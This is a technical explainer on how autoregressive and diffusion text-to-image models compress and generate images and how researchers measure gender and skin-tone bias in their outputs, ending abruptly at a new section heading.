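# Autoregressive and Diffusion Text-to-Image Models: How They Work and How Each Reproduces Bias in Its Training Data

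## What text-to-image models learn and how bias in their pictures is measured

A text-to-image model is a computer program that produces a picture to match a written description, called a prompt. OpenAI's DALL-E brought the technology to wide attention in January 2021, and Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, followed in August 2022. People now use these models for advertising, films, games, teaching material and political campaigns. A prompt usually leaves many details unspecified. "A photo of an engineer" doesn't specify gender, age or skin colour, but the picture will show a person with an apparent gender, age and skin colour. Researchers have repeatedly found that these unrequested details follow stereotypes. Developers build the models in two main ways, and studies comparing the two have reached different conclusions about which one stereotypes more.

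Every text-to-image model contains a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers gradually until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples, called the training data. These examples are pictures paired with captions, short texts that describe them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, the versions studied in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023), were trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of web images whose English part has 2.3 billion pairs. Many of the networks are transformers, which treat their input as a sequence of pieces and compute, for each piece, how much weight to give to every other.

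The network learns a probability distribution over images given a prompt, written p(x | y), where x is the image and y is the prompt. For "a photo of an engineer", it gives some images a high probability and most arrangements of pixels a probability close to zero. Each picture a user receives is a sample, meaning one image drawn at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt with different random numbers produces a picture of a different engineer.

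An autoregressive model generates an image piece by piece, picking each piece from probabilities that depend on the prompt and the pieces already generated. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, using the prompt to guide each step, until an image remains. Both kinds of model produce a distribution over images, so researchers can measure bias in both with the same tools.

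Bias therefore has to be judged from the group share, the fraction of pictures that show a given demographic group, and not from a single picture of a male engineer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, define the share as the total probability of all images for a prompt that belong to the group, and bias as the difference between that share and a chosen target. Researchers can't add up the probabilities of all possible images, so they estimate the share by generating a batch and counting, which introduces sampling error. With 100 pictures and a share near 50%, the 95% margin is about 9.8 percentage points either way, as Gupta and Brown (2026) note in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. With nine pictures, it is about 33 points.

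### Four things called bias

Studies differ in the target they use. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 papers in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* and found differing definitions of bias and no shared way to measure it. Four meanings of bias need to be distinguished.

The simplest measure is skew against equal shares. It compares the pictures with an even split of 50% women and 50% men, so it needs no outside data. Most studies use some form of it.

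To measure skew against a real population, researchers take their target from statistics, usually on the workforce of the country in question. They have to match the words of a prompt to official job categories, and Gupta and Brown acknowledge that the match can be rough. US statistics separate janitors and building cleaners (about 29% women) from maids and housekeeping cleaners (about 89% women), so Gupta and Brown used a weighted figure of 46% for the prompt "cleaner". Their figure for "scientist", 48% women, pools physicists (about 20%), biologists (about 50%) and psychologists (about 75%). "Babysitter" had no category, so they used childcare workers. The target also depends on the country, and *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores models against both American and European figures.

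Bias amplification compares the outputs with the training data. Seshadri and colleagues compute it for each occupation as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. In their example women make up 25% of the engineers in the training data and 10% of those in the outputs, so A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. A positive value means that the model has pushed an existing imbalance further. The absolute values would hide a reversal, where a job is mostly female in the data and mostly male in the outputs, and Seshadri and colleagues drop such occupations from the calculation.

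T is the hard part to measure, because captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, while a neutral prompt doesn't mention it at all. In the training data, 68% of the examples with female mechanics have an explicit gender word in the caption, against 30% of those with male mechanics. When Seshadri and colleagues kept only the engineer captions without gender words, the share of women in the training pictures fell to 10%, the same as in the outputs, and the amplification disappeared. Any claim that a model amplifies its data therefore depends on which captions count as equivalent to the prompt. Many claims of "amplification" are not about training data. Gupta and Brown use the word for the gap between a model's outputs and the workforce, as does Contreras (2025) in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*. Below, it always means an excess over the training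 data.

Stereotyped content concerns how people look and what surrounds them. Measuring each group's share of the pictures does not detect it, since a model can show as many women as men and still put only the men in suits. Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022), in *DALL-EVAL*, tested for 15 such items, including skirts, suits and ties, and compared prompts for "a man who works as" something with the same prompts for "a woman". Ties appeared almost only on the men. Other work in the survey by Wan and colleagues looks at handbags, picture quality, and who gets the powerful role when two people share a scene. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, also measure how much the pictures within one racial group resemble each other, since a model may show a group often but always with nearly the same face.

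A made-up occupation shows how far the three numerical references can diverge. Suppose that men are 70% of the people in the training pictures for the job, 60% of the actual workforce, and 90% of the people in a model's outputs. The model then shows 40 points more men than an even split, 30 more than the workforce and 20 more than its own training data. All three references condemn it, to different degrees. They stop agreeing once the outputs are less extreme:

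| Men in the outputs | Gap to equal shares (50%) | Gap to the workforce (60%) | Gap to the training data (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +40 | +30 | +20 |
| 70% | +20 | +10 | 0 |
| 60% | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| 50% | 0 | −10 | −20 |

A model that shows 70% men matches its training data but overstates the share of men in the job. A model that shows 60% matches the workforce and is less skewed than its training data, but it still shows more men than an even split would. No calculation can settle which comparison is right. Mucher and colleagues call this a normative question and leave it to the institutions that use the models. Zhao and colleagues keep separate scores for how the world "should be" and how it is.

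The training-data column matters most for comparing designs, because a generator's design accounts only for the difference between its pictures and its training data. It is also the hardest column to fill in, since few developers publish their data, so most comparisons use equal shares as the baseline instead. This would be fine if both models had learned from the same pictures and captions, because any difference in skew would then also be a difference in amplification. If they learned from different data, the data alone could explain the difference in skew.

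### The three measures

Mean absolute deviation, or MAD, is the average distance between the group shares and an even split. With N groups and shares p₁ to p_N,

MAD = (1/N) × Σ |pᵢ − 1/N|

The score is 0 when all groups appear equally often and reaches its maximum when every picture shows the same group. The maximum depends on the number of groups and is 0.5 for two genders but 0.18 for the ten skin tones that Cho and colleagues use. A score of 0.17 is therefore moderate for gender but close to the worst possible for skin tone.

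Representation disparity, or RD, compares the groups with one another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, take the absolute difference in share for every pair of groups and average over the pairs. For K groups there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so

RD = [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ |pᵢ − pⱼ|, summed over all pairs i < j

In the example above, with 90% men, MAD is half of |0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|, which is 0.4. There is only one pair of groups, so RD is |0.9 − 0.1|, or 0.8. RD is always twice MAD when there are two groups. If p is one group's share, MAD is |p − 0.5| and RD is |p − (1 − p)| = 2 × |p − 0.5|. A gender RD of 0.8 in one study and a gender MAD of 0.4 in another therefore describe the same skew, and comparing them without converting one would suggest a difference that does not exist.

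With more than two groups, there is no fixed conversion between MAD and RD. Shares of 40, 40, 10 and 10% and shares of 50, 30, 10 and 10% both give a MAD of 0.15, but the RD is 0.20 for the first and 0.23 for the second. The maximum RD also falls as groups are added. It is 2/K for K groups, or 0.5 for four racial groups and 0.25 for the eight combinations of race and gender. A race score of 0.48 in the study by Liu and colleagues thus means that nearly every picture shows the same group. Zhao and colleagues use the same name for a measure that divides the sum of differences by K − 1, which keeps the maximum at 1. The two versions agree for gender, but for four racial groups theirs is twice as large.

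Both measures must be calculated for each prompt and then averaged. A model that draws every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman may show 50% men overall, which would make it look balanced. But small batches inflate the per-prompt score. Nine pictures, the number Cho and colleagues generated per prompt, cannot split evenly between two genders, so even a generator with no skew would average a MAD of about 0.14. With 160 pictures per prompt, the number Liu and colleagues generated, it would average about 0.03.

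Neither MAD nor RD shows which group is overrepresented. A model whose pictures of nurses show 90% men gets the same score as one whose pictures show 90% women, though only the second follows the stereotype. The majority-association share does measure direction. For each prompt, researchers decide in advance which group dominates the role, in the training data, in the workforce or by common stereotype, and then calculate the fraction of pictures that show this group. With two genders, 50% means no association, 100% means every picture fits the expected pattern, and anything below 50% means the model goes against it. The nurse pictures with 90% men would score 10%. Contreras provides the data needed to calculate this share across 13 models, with men appearing in 93.0% of pictures for male-stereotyped jobs and 22.5% for female-stereotyped ones.

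### Labelling the people in the pictures

All these numbers depend on a label for each picture, and with thousands of pictures, software assigns most of the labels. Some studies use a classifier built for faces, such as DeepFace or FairFace. Others use CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, to check whether a picture better matches "a man" or "a woman". Cho and colleagues asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, a question about gender, and Mucher and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash choose one racial category per picture. Seshadri and colleagues first discarded images without exactly one detectable face, then those for which CLIP's confidence in the gender was below 0.9. Such filters make the remaining labels more reliable but exclude people who are hard to classify.

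Measuring skin tone takes more steps, because a pixel's colour depends on the lighting as well as the skin. Cho and colleagues locate the face, then estimate the illumination and the skin's underlying colour. They compute an angle from that colour's lightness and yellow-blue component, and use it to assign the nearest of the ten tones on the Monk scale, a standard set of skin-colour swatches.

The software has scored well in tests on generated pictures, though some of the tests were small or probably used easy cases. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), FairFace and CLIP classified gender correctly in more than 99% of 1,832 faces and race in 95 to 96%, while DeepFace reached 93% for gender and 88% for race. The prompts for those pictures named the race and gender, which probably made the faces easier to classify than those from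 a neutral prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested their own classifier on 720 pictures that included flawed and partly hidden faces. It was correct on gender in 98.9% of cases and on skin tone in 90.4%, and its mistakes often involved odd lighting, artistic styles, distortions or covered faces. Gupta and Brown compared DeepFace with one reviewer's judgement on only 50 images and found agreement on 48, which is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere between about 87% and 99%.

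Even an accurate classifier can misstate a group share. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, set out why. If p is the true share of men, a the rate at which the classifier labels men correctly and b the rate for women, the measured share of men will on average be

m = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If the true share is 90% and both rates are 97%, the measured share is 87.6%. Equal error rates in both directions pull the result towards 50% and make a skewed model look less skewed than it is. On about 9,000 hand-labelled faces from an older type of image generator, Teo and colleagues found that a gender classifier with roughly 97% accuracy gave a share that was off by 4.98% of the true value. Solving the equation for p, with a and b known from a validation set, cut the error to 0.62%. Few bias studies apply this correction, and some of the fairness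 improvements reported in earlier papers were smaller than the measurement error.

Classifier errors affect comparisons between designs because the error rate depends on how well a model draws faces. Cho and colleagues left one small autoregressive model out of their bias test because its pictures were too distorted to interpret, but a model that only blurs faces would stay in. If the classifier is right on only 80% of those faces, a true share of 90% men is measured as 74%, and the gender MAD drops from 0.40 to 0.24. A weak image generator could therefore seem less biased only because the classifier misreads more of its faces.

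Classifiers can also make more errors in one direction than the other. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial gender classifiers misclassified more than 30% of darker-skinned women but almost no lighter-skinned men. A classifier with that fault would label some of the women in a model's pictures as men, and the number mislabeled would rise with the number of dark-skinned women the model draws.

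Human labels avoid some of these problems and share others. In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), three annotators judged each clip, could choose "Other" or "Can't answer", and decided by majority. Their labels still record how a figure looks to the annotators, and a generated figure has no actual identity to check them against. People also often disagree when labelling race. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, had two people label 648 images from a web dataset and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two reached 0.654 with each other, and their average agreement with the classifier was 0.638. The classifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement was very high. Cho and colleagues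 avoid race because it is a social category that nobody can reliably read from a face, whereas skin tone is at least visible.

Studies usually label gender as binary. Only 6 of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed went beyond men and women, so almost nothing can be learned from the published figures about how models depict anyone else. Girrbach and colleagues added the labels "unclear" and "mixed", and found that their classifier no longer matched human judgement reliably when the person was smaller than about 30 pixels a side. They also found that it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. A distant figure in a hard hat may therefore be labelled "man" because of the stereotyped outfit, and a bias in content would then be counted as a bias in group share.

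## How images are compressed into discrete tokens or continuous latents

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and both kinds of generator need a lot of computation to handle that many. A transformer compares every piece of the image with every other, so using one piece per pixel would mean about 4.3 billion comparisons in each layer, against about 1 million if the image is divided into 1,024 pieces. A diffusion model has to process the whole image at each of many steps. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the most powerful pixel-based diffusion models of the time would take 150 to 1,000 days on one V100 graphics processor. Generating 50,000 images with such a model took about five days.

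Much of that effort goes into detail that people can barely see, so developers split the job between two networks. An autoencoder learns to shrink images and restore them, and the generator learns only from the shrunken versions. The autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns the image into a smaller array of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the array back into an image (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*). Training adjusts both until the restored image is close to the original. To create an image, the generator produces a new array from a prompt and the decoder turns it into pixels.

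The generator therefore never receives an original photograph, and the decoder produces every picture a user sees. If the autoencoder changes how some people look, the generator learns from the changed faces.

### A codebook of image parts

Most autoregressive models need a fixed vocabulary, because they assign a probability to every possible next piece, as a language model does with words. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, showed how to learn such a vocabulary for images. Their vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, has an encoder that turns the image into a grid of vectors, which are lists of numbers, and a codebook of K vectors of the same length. At each position in the grid, the tokeniser picks the codebook entry nearest to the encoder's output:

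k = argminⱼ ‖z(x) − eⱼ‖

Here z(x) is the encoder's output at that position, eⱼ is entry j of the codebook, and argmin returns the j with the smallest distance. The index k is the token. The decoder uses k to look up the codebook entry and has no access to z(x).

Suppose a codebook contains the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.2) for a patch. The distances from this vector to the three entries are 0.22, 1.20 and 0.81, so the decoder receives the nearest entry, (1, 0). It cannot recover the difference between (0.9, 0.2) and (1, 0), and every patch whose vector is closest to (1, 0) gets the same token.

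The discrete autoencoder in OpenAI's original DALL-E turned a 256 by 256 image into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, each chosen from a codebook of 8,192 entries. Each token takes 13 bits (2¹³ = 8,192), so the 1,024 tokens take 13,312 bits. The uncompressed image, with three 8-bit color values per pixel, takes 1,572,864 bits, about 118 times as many.

Training has to adjust the encoder, the decoder and the codebook together. With a squared-error measure of reconstruction, the VQ-VAE loss is

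L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg[z(x)] − e‖² + β‖z(x) − sg[e]‖²

where x is the image, x̂ the reconstruction and e the chosen entry. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", marks a quantity that training treats as a constant in that term. The reconstruction term improves the encoder and decoder. The codebook term moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output, and the commitment term keeps the encoder's output close to the entry. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 made little difference. Many later systems drop the codebook term and instead set each entry to a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it, which, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, keeps the entry near their centre.

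Training relies on gradients, which estimate how a small change in each number would alter the loss. The nearest-entry step interferes with this because a small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the same entry nearest, so the gradient is zero and the encoder learns nothing. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore copy the gradient at the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output, as if the lookup had not happened. The copy is a good approximation only while the two vectors are close together, and *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) says the commitment term is there to keep them close. DALL-E's autoencoder instead used a smooth random choice among entries that becomes sharper during training.

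Training with squared error tends to blur fine detail. If the decoder lacks the exact position of each hair or pore, it minimises the expected error by outputting the average of the possibilities, which looks blurred. *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) introduced VQGAN to address this. VQGAN replaces the squared pixel error with a perceptual loss, which compares the original and the reconstruction inside a network trained to recognise images. It also adds an adversarial loss, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real patches from reconstructed ones, while the decoder learns to produce patches that the discriminator classifies as real.

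VQGAN scored much better than DALL-E's autoencoder on Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images' features in a recognition network. A lower FID means a closer match. On the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, DALL-E's autoencoder scored 32.01, while a VQGAN with the same 32 by 32 grid and 8,192 codebook entries scored 1.49.

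That improvement is mostly in realism. On the same images, Rombach and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, of 22.8 decibels for DALL-E's autoencoder and 23.1 for their own discrete autoencoder with the same downsampling and twice as many codebook entries. Yet the FID of their autoencoder was 1.14. An adversarially trained decoder fills gaps with texture that looks real, whether or not it matches the original. In faces, it replaces missing detail with detail typical of the training pictures.

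### Continuous latents

Diffusion models predict continuous values, so they don't need a vocabulary. Rombach and colleagues kept VQGAN's perceptual and adversarial losses but let the encoder output continuous values. Their design, latent diffusion, is the basis of Stable Diffusion. An encoder with downsampling factor f divides the image's height and width by f and represents each position in the resulting grid with c numbers, called channels.

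With f = 8 and c = 4, a 512 by 512 image becomes a 64 by 64 by 4 latent, which has 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432, or 48 times fewer. This ratio isn't comparable with DALL-E's 118 because it counts numbers rather than bits. If each number takes 16 bits, the latent takes 262,144 bits, while a 64 by 64 grid of tokens from DALL-E's codebook would take 53,248. The latent therefore uses about five times as many bits, although its numbers may not all carry useful detail.

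Without some constraint, the encoder could scatter its latents over an enormous range, which would make them hard for a generator to learn. The usual remedy comes from the variational autoencoder. For each latent number the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the latent is μ + σε, where ε is random noise. Training adds a penalty

KL = ½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − log σᵢ² − 1)

which is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1. At that point the latents would be pure noise and say nothing about the image, so Rombach and colleagues give the penalty a weight of only about one millionth. They also tested a codebook as the constraint, with the lookup moved into the decoder, and some diffusion models trained on those latents produced better pictures. Diffusion doesn't strictly require the continuous design, then, even though the two usually go together.

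Their tests also show how much a codebook worsens reconstruction. At 8 times downsampling, reconstruction FID on the ImageNet validation images was 0.90 for the continuous autoencoder and 1.14 for the discrete one, a small difference. At 16 times, it was 0.87 for a continuous autoencoder with 16 channels and 5.15 for a discrete one with 16,384 codebook entries. Continuous autoencoders can make up for a coarser grid with more channels. *Computational Tradeoffs in Image Synthesis* (2024) compared continuous autoencoders trained on the same web images at 8 times downsampling and found that the reconstruction score improved from 2.41 with 4 channels to 1.06 with 16.

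Halving the downsampling factor quadruples the number of tokens, which is a reason to use a coarser grid in autoregressive models. Esser and colleagues kept the transformer's window at 256 tokens and varied the downsampling factor, which changed how much of a face the window covered. At a factor of 8, some faces had a beard on only one side, and consistent faces required a factor of 16. Diffusion models work best at an intermediate factor. Rombach and colleagues found that factors of 1 and 2 made training slow, and that a factor of 32 lost too much information.

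### What gets lost

Scores averaged over whole photographs hide damage to small details. *TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests 19 autoencoders only on faces and text. It compares 17,700 faces with their reconstructions using a face-recognition network, whose similarity score is 1 for an identical face. It also counts how many of 76,126 pieces of text a text-recognition program still reads correctly after reconstruction. The table gives a selection of the results at 256 by 256 pixels. The rows for SD-XL, SD-3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which are diffusion models, describe their autoencoders.

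| Autoencoder | Type | Downsampling | Face similarity, all | Face similarity, small faces | Text read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (image only resized) | – | – | 0.93 | 0.85 | 93.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | continuous | 8× | 0.76 | 0.52 | 75.9% |
| SD-3.5 | continuous | 8× | 0.70 | 0.43 | 67.0% |
| VA-VAE | continuous | 16× | 0.49 | 0.22 | 37.0% |
| SD-XL | continuous | 8× | 0.42 | 0.18 | 34.2% |
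| Open-MAGVIT2 | discrete | 8× | 0.48 | 0.23 | 40.2% |
| LlamaGen | discrete | 8× | 0.40 | 0.17 | 29.4% |
| UniTok | discrete | 16× | 0.35 | 0.15 | 44.6% |
| LlamaGen | discrete | 16× | 0.15 | 0.07 | 4.3% |
| VQGAN | discrete | 16× | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.1% |

The best continuous autoencoders preserve faces and text far better than discrete tokenisers, but performance doesn't depend only on whether the representation is continuous or discrete. When both downsample by a factor of 8, the discrete Open-MAGVIT2 beats SD-XL's continuous autoencoder on both faces and text. LlamaGen's face score falls from 0.40 to 0.15 when its downsampling factor rises from 8 to 16. Most discrete tokenisers use a factor of 16, so many autoregressive models train on images in which small faces have lost nearly all identifying detail.

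Adding text-rich training images helped much less than reducing the downsampling. When Wu and colleagues added 230,000 such images to ImageNet, the share of text read correctly with a 16 times downsampling tokeniser rose only from 3.0% to 3.9%. With 8 times downsampling and ImageNet alone, it was 26.0%. They did not run a similar test for faces.

Reconstruction scores from different test sets can't be compared. In *VTBench* (Lin, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the 8-times LlamaGen tokeniser has a reconstruction FID of 0.46 on ImageNet's validation images. On the face and text images of Wu and colleagues, it scores 8.65, but shrinking and re-enlarging those images alone gives 5.39.

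### Unused entries and newer tokenisers

A bigger codebook should preserve more of the image, but training often leaves many entries unused. Training updates an entry only when it is the nearest one to some encoder output, so an entry that starts far from these outputs can stay unused. If a tokeniser with 8,192 entries uses only 1,024 of them, each token carries at most 10 bits instead of 13. *InsightTok* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) periodically restarts entries that have gone unused for a long time. *Vector-quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (2021) found that the logit-Laplace loss, a different model of pixel error, also increased codebook use.

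Other designs don't use a learned codebook. Lin and colleagues describe lookup-free quantisation, which maps the encoder's output to a short list of binary values and uses that list as the token. Eighteen binary values give 262,144 possible tokens with no table to search. Binary spherical quantisation first scales each vector to length 1, which limits the rounding error. Multi-scale tokenisers such as VAR encode a coarse version of the image, then encode what that version missed at a finer scale, and so on. The extra scales require more tokens. For a 512 by 512 image, VAR uses 2,240 tokens, compared with 1,024 for a single grid with 16 times downsampling.

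Other tokenisers learn to encode what an image shows as well as to reconstruct its pixels. This suits unified multimodal models, which interpret images as well as generate them. UniTok does this with discrete tokens and VA-VAE with continuous latents. UniTok's text score is ten times LlamaGen's at the same downsampling, but Wu and colleagues credit its use of several codebooks at once, so training on meaning may have contributed little to that result. Such training could also introduce associations from the network or captions that supply the meaning, and a reconstruction score would not detect them.

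Yue and colleagues trained a tokeniser, InsightTok, to preserve faces and lettering. During training, their program finds each face in the original image, aligns it by the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, and cuts out the same region from the reconstruction. It then compares the two crops inside a face-recognition network and adds the difference to the loss. It compares lettering in the same way, using a text-recognition network. At 512 by 512 pixels, with 1,024 tokens and 16,384 codebook entries, InsightTok raised face similarity from LlamaGen's 0.25 to 0.36 and the share of text read correctly from 15% to 53%. Both tokenisers have an FID of 0.69 on ImageNet, so the usual score does not reflect the improvement at all, and it could just as easily fail to reflect a difference between groups of people.

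### Reconstruction error by skin tone and face type

There is good reason to suspect such a difference, because an autoencoder learns to minimise average error over its training images. When it has too few bits to reproduce every face accurately, it does best on average by restoring common features well and replacing rare ones with something more typical. If most faces in the training data have light skin, the autoencoder could lighten darker skin. Rombach and colleagues left open how far their combination of adversarial training and diffusion misrepresents the data.

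Liu and colleagues audited the tokeniser in one unified model, but no other published study appears to have measured how well a text-to-image model's autoencoder restores faces of different skin tones or face types. The closest evidence comes from neural codecs, networks that compress photographs for storage or transmission. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) trained nine codecs on faces of 64 by 64 pixels, then used classifiers to check whether skin type, eye shape, hair and other features survived compression. They measured bias as the largest difference in accuracy between racial groups.

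As the bit rate fell, African faces became visibly lighter, while the other groups' skin changed less. Standard measures of pixel error and structural similarity were almost identical across races, so they didn't reveal this. The lightening wasn't only a classifier error, because human annotators' accuracy on the skin type of African faces also dropped, by 32% at about 0.02 bits per pixel. The classifier's accuracy dropped further because blur alone can make it misjudge skin type. In a separate test, blurring the original photographs without compressing them made it label more than 30% of the African faces as a much lighter type, compared with at most 6% in other groups. Blurry faces can therefore distort skin-tone scores as well as gender labels.

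Balanced training data did not reliably fix the problem. One racially balanced dataset reduced the bias at medium bit rates, but another did not and sometimes increased it. A codec trained only on African faces still lightened some of them, perhaps because the darkest skin type was a minority within that set. Training on the darkest type alone clearly improved the results. Among the codec designs, the diffusion-based ones had the largest skin-type bias and the one trained with an adversarial loss had the smallest. The order was reversed for eye shape, where Asian faces lost the most. The diffusion-based codecs use diffusion to decompress a photograph, so the ranking can't be applied to text-to-image models.

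The bit rates of the codecs that Qiu and colleagues studied overlap with those of image tokenisers. The discrete tokenisers that Yue and colleagues compared use between 0.05 and 0.10 bits per pixel. In a 512 by 512 picture with 16 times downsampling and a vocabulary of 16,384 entries, a face 64 pixels wide gets about 16 tokens, or 224 bits, the same as it would get from one of the codecs at 0.055 bits per pixel. A general tokeniser's vocabulary also has to cover everything else, whereas those codecs handled only faces. A portrait 256 pixels wide gets 16 times as many bits, so the risk of lightening should be greatest for small faces and group scenes. Continuous latents can hold more information about the same face and should be less prone to lightening, but nobody seems to have checked.

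Differences between groups shrink when compression keeps more data per image. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (Hurtik and Sochor, 2026), a report from the face-recognition company Innovatrics, tested whether software could still match compressed faces to the right person. A limit of 1,024 bytes per face is about 0.65 bits per pixel for a face 112 pixels wide, roughly 12 times the rate of a typical discrete tokeniser. At that limit, compression widened the gap in matching errors between skin tones by at most 1.7 percentage points for every codec except JPEG 2000, which added 3.4 to 5.0. Errors did not rise steadily with darker skin. At 512 bytes, the gap between ethnic groups reached 8 to 12 points for ordinary JPEG but stayed near 0.5 for the company's own codec, which was trained to preserve identity. Heavy compression can therefore preserve identity about equally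 well across groups, but the study did not measure whether it made skin look lighter.

An autoencoder has no access to the prompt. It can lighten dark skin or alter the shape of eyes, and it may respond to visible context such as a hard hat, but it cannot learn to associate the word "engineer" with men. Stereotypes tied to the wording of a prompt must therefore come from the generator or the text encoder. Skin tone can be changed by the autoencoder itself, so a study that compares it between an autoregressive and a diffusion model would first need to pass real photographs of each skin tone through both autoencoders and measure the change.

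## How autoregressive models generate an image

An autoregressive generator learns from images and captions together. It treats an image as a sequence of n tokens, z₁ to zₙ, usually in rows from the top left. It splits the probability of the whole image, given a prompt y, into one factor per token:

p(z₁, …, zₙ | y) = p(z₁ | y) × p(z₂ | z₁, y) × … × p(zₙ | z₁, …, zₙ₋₁, y)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly for any order of the tokens. Nobody could list a probability for every possible image, but a transformer can compute one for every codebook entry at a single position, n times over. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Context Matters*, give in a form that covers most current designs:

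L = −Σ log pθ(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, y), summed over all tokens i

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the token that comes next in the training image. During training, the network receives the image's actual earlier tokens rather than its own predictions, so it can learn from every position in one pass. This method is called teacher forcing.

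### A four-token image

Take a 2 by 2 grid in which the top two tokens show hair and the bottom two show clothing. (Real codebook entries stand for small patches and rarely have such tidy meanings.) For the prompt "a photo of an engineer", a model might generate a picture like this:

| Position | Token drawn | Probability given the earlier tokens | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | short hair | 0.80 | 0.80 |
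| Top right | short hair | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Bottom left | jacket | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Bottom right | jacket | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The whole image has a probability of 0.67. If it were a training example, its loss would be −ln 0.67, or 0.40. An image of an engineer with long hair and a jacket might have a probability of 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.98, or 0.11, and a loss of 2.19.

The first token removes most of the uncertainty about the hair. Before the model draws it, the chance of short hair on both sides is 76%. Afterwards, the chance is 95% if the token is short hair and zero if it is long hair. In one picture out of twenty, the second token doesn't match the first, and the person has short hair on one side and long hair on the other.

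Training pushes the network to match the proportions in its data, because matching them gives the lowest average loss. Suppose that 80% of the engineers in the training data have short hair in the top left position. A network that gives short hair a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.500 there. One that gives it 90% has an average loss of 0.545, because its higher loss on the rarer long-haired examples outweighs its lower loss on the short-haired ones. Real networks only approximate the proportions, and developers often adjust the probabilities when they generate pictures, so an autoregressive model can still end up more skewed than its data.

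### From prompt to picture

OpenAI's original DALL-E, described in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov et al., 2021), treats text and image as a single stream of tokens. It generates an image from a prompt in four steps.

1. A text tokeniser splits the prompt into at most 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 16,384 word pieces. Learned padding tokens fill the unused places.
2. A transformer with 12 billion parameters processes the text and outputs 8,192 scores, one per codebook entry. A standard function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the program draws one entry at random.
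3. The program adds that token to the sequence and runs the transformer again. Each new image token can draw on the whole prompt and, to save computation, on a selection of the earlier image tokens.
4. After 1,024 draws, the grid is complete and the decoder turns it into a picture.

Ramesh and colleagues trained the transformer on 250 million image-text pairs from the internet. It learned to predict both the captions and the images, but they weighted the image loss seven times as heavily as the caption loss.

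"Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation", the paper that introduced DALL-E, used CLIP to choose which samples to publish. The transformer generated 512 images for each caption, and CLIP picked the one that best matched it. This selection can change how often each group appears. If CLIP rates a man in a hard hat as a better match for "engineer" than a woman in one, the selected images will include a larger share of men, even if the transformer generates men and women equally often.

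CogView, another early model, had the same single-stream layout. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) gave Google's Parti two transformers, one to encode up to 128 text tokens and another to generate 1,024 image tokens from the result. In early tests with 350 to 750 million parameters, this design had lower training loss and produced better pictures than a single stream. It also let them pretrain the text encoder on ordinary web text before introducing image tokens, which could carry stereotypes from written language into the pictures. They built versions of Parti with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, and found that larger models produced better-looking pictures that matched their prompts more closely. A small separate network enlarged the pictures to as much as 1,024 by 1,024 pixels without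 using the prompt.

### Language models that generate images

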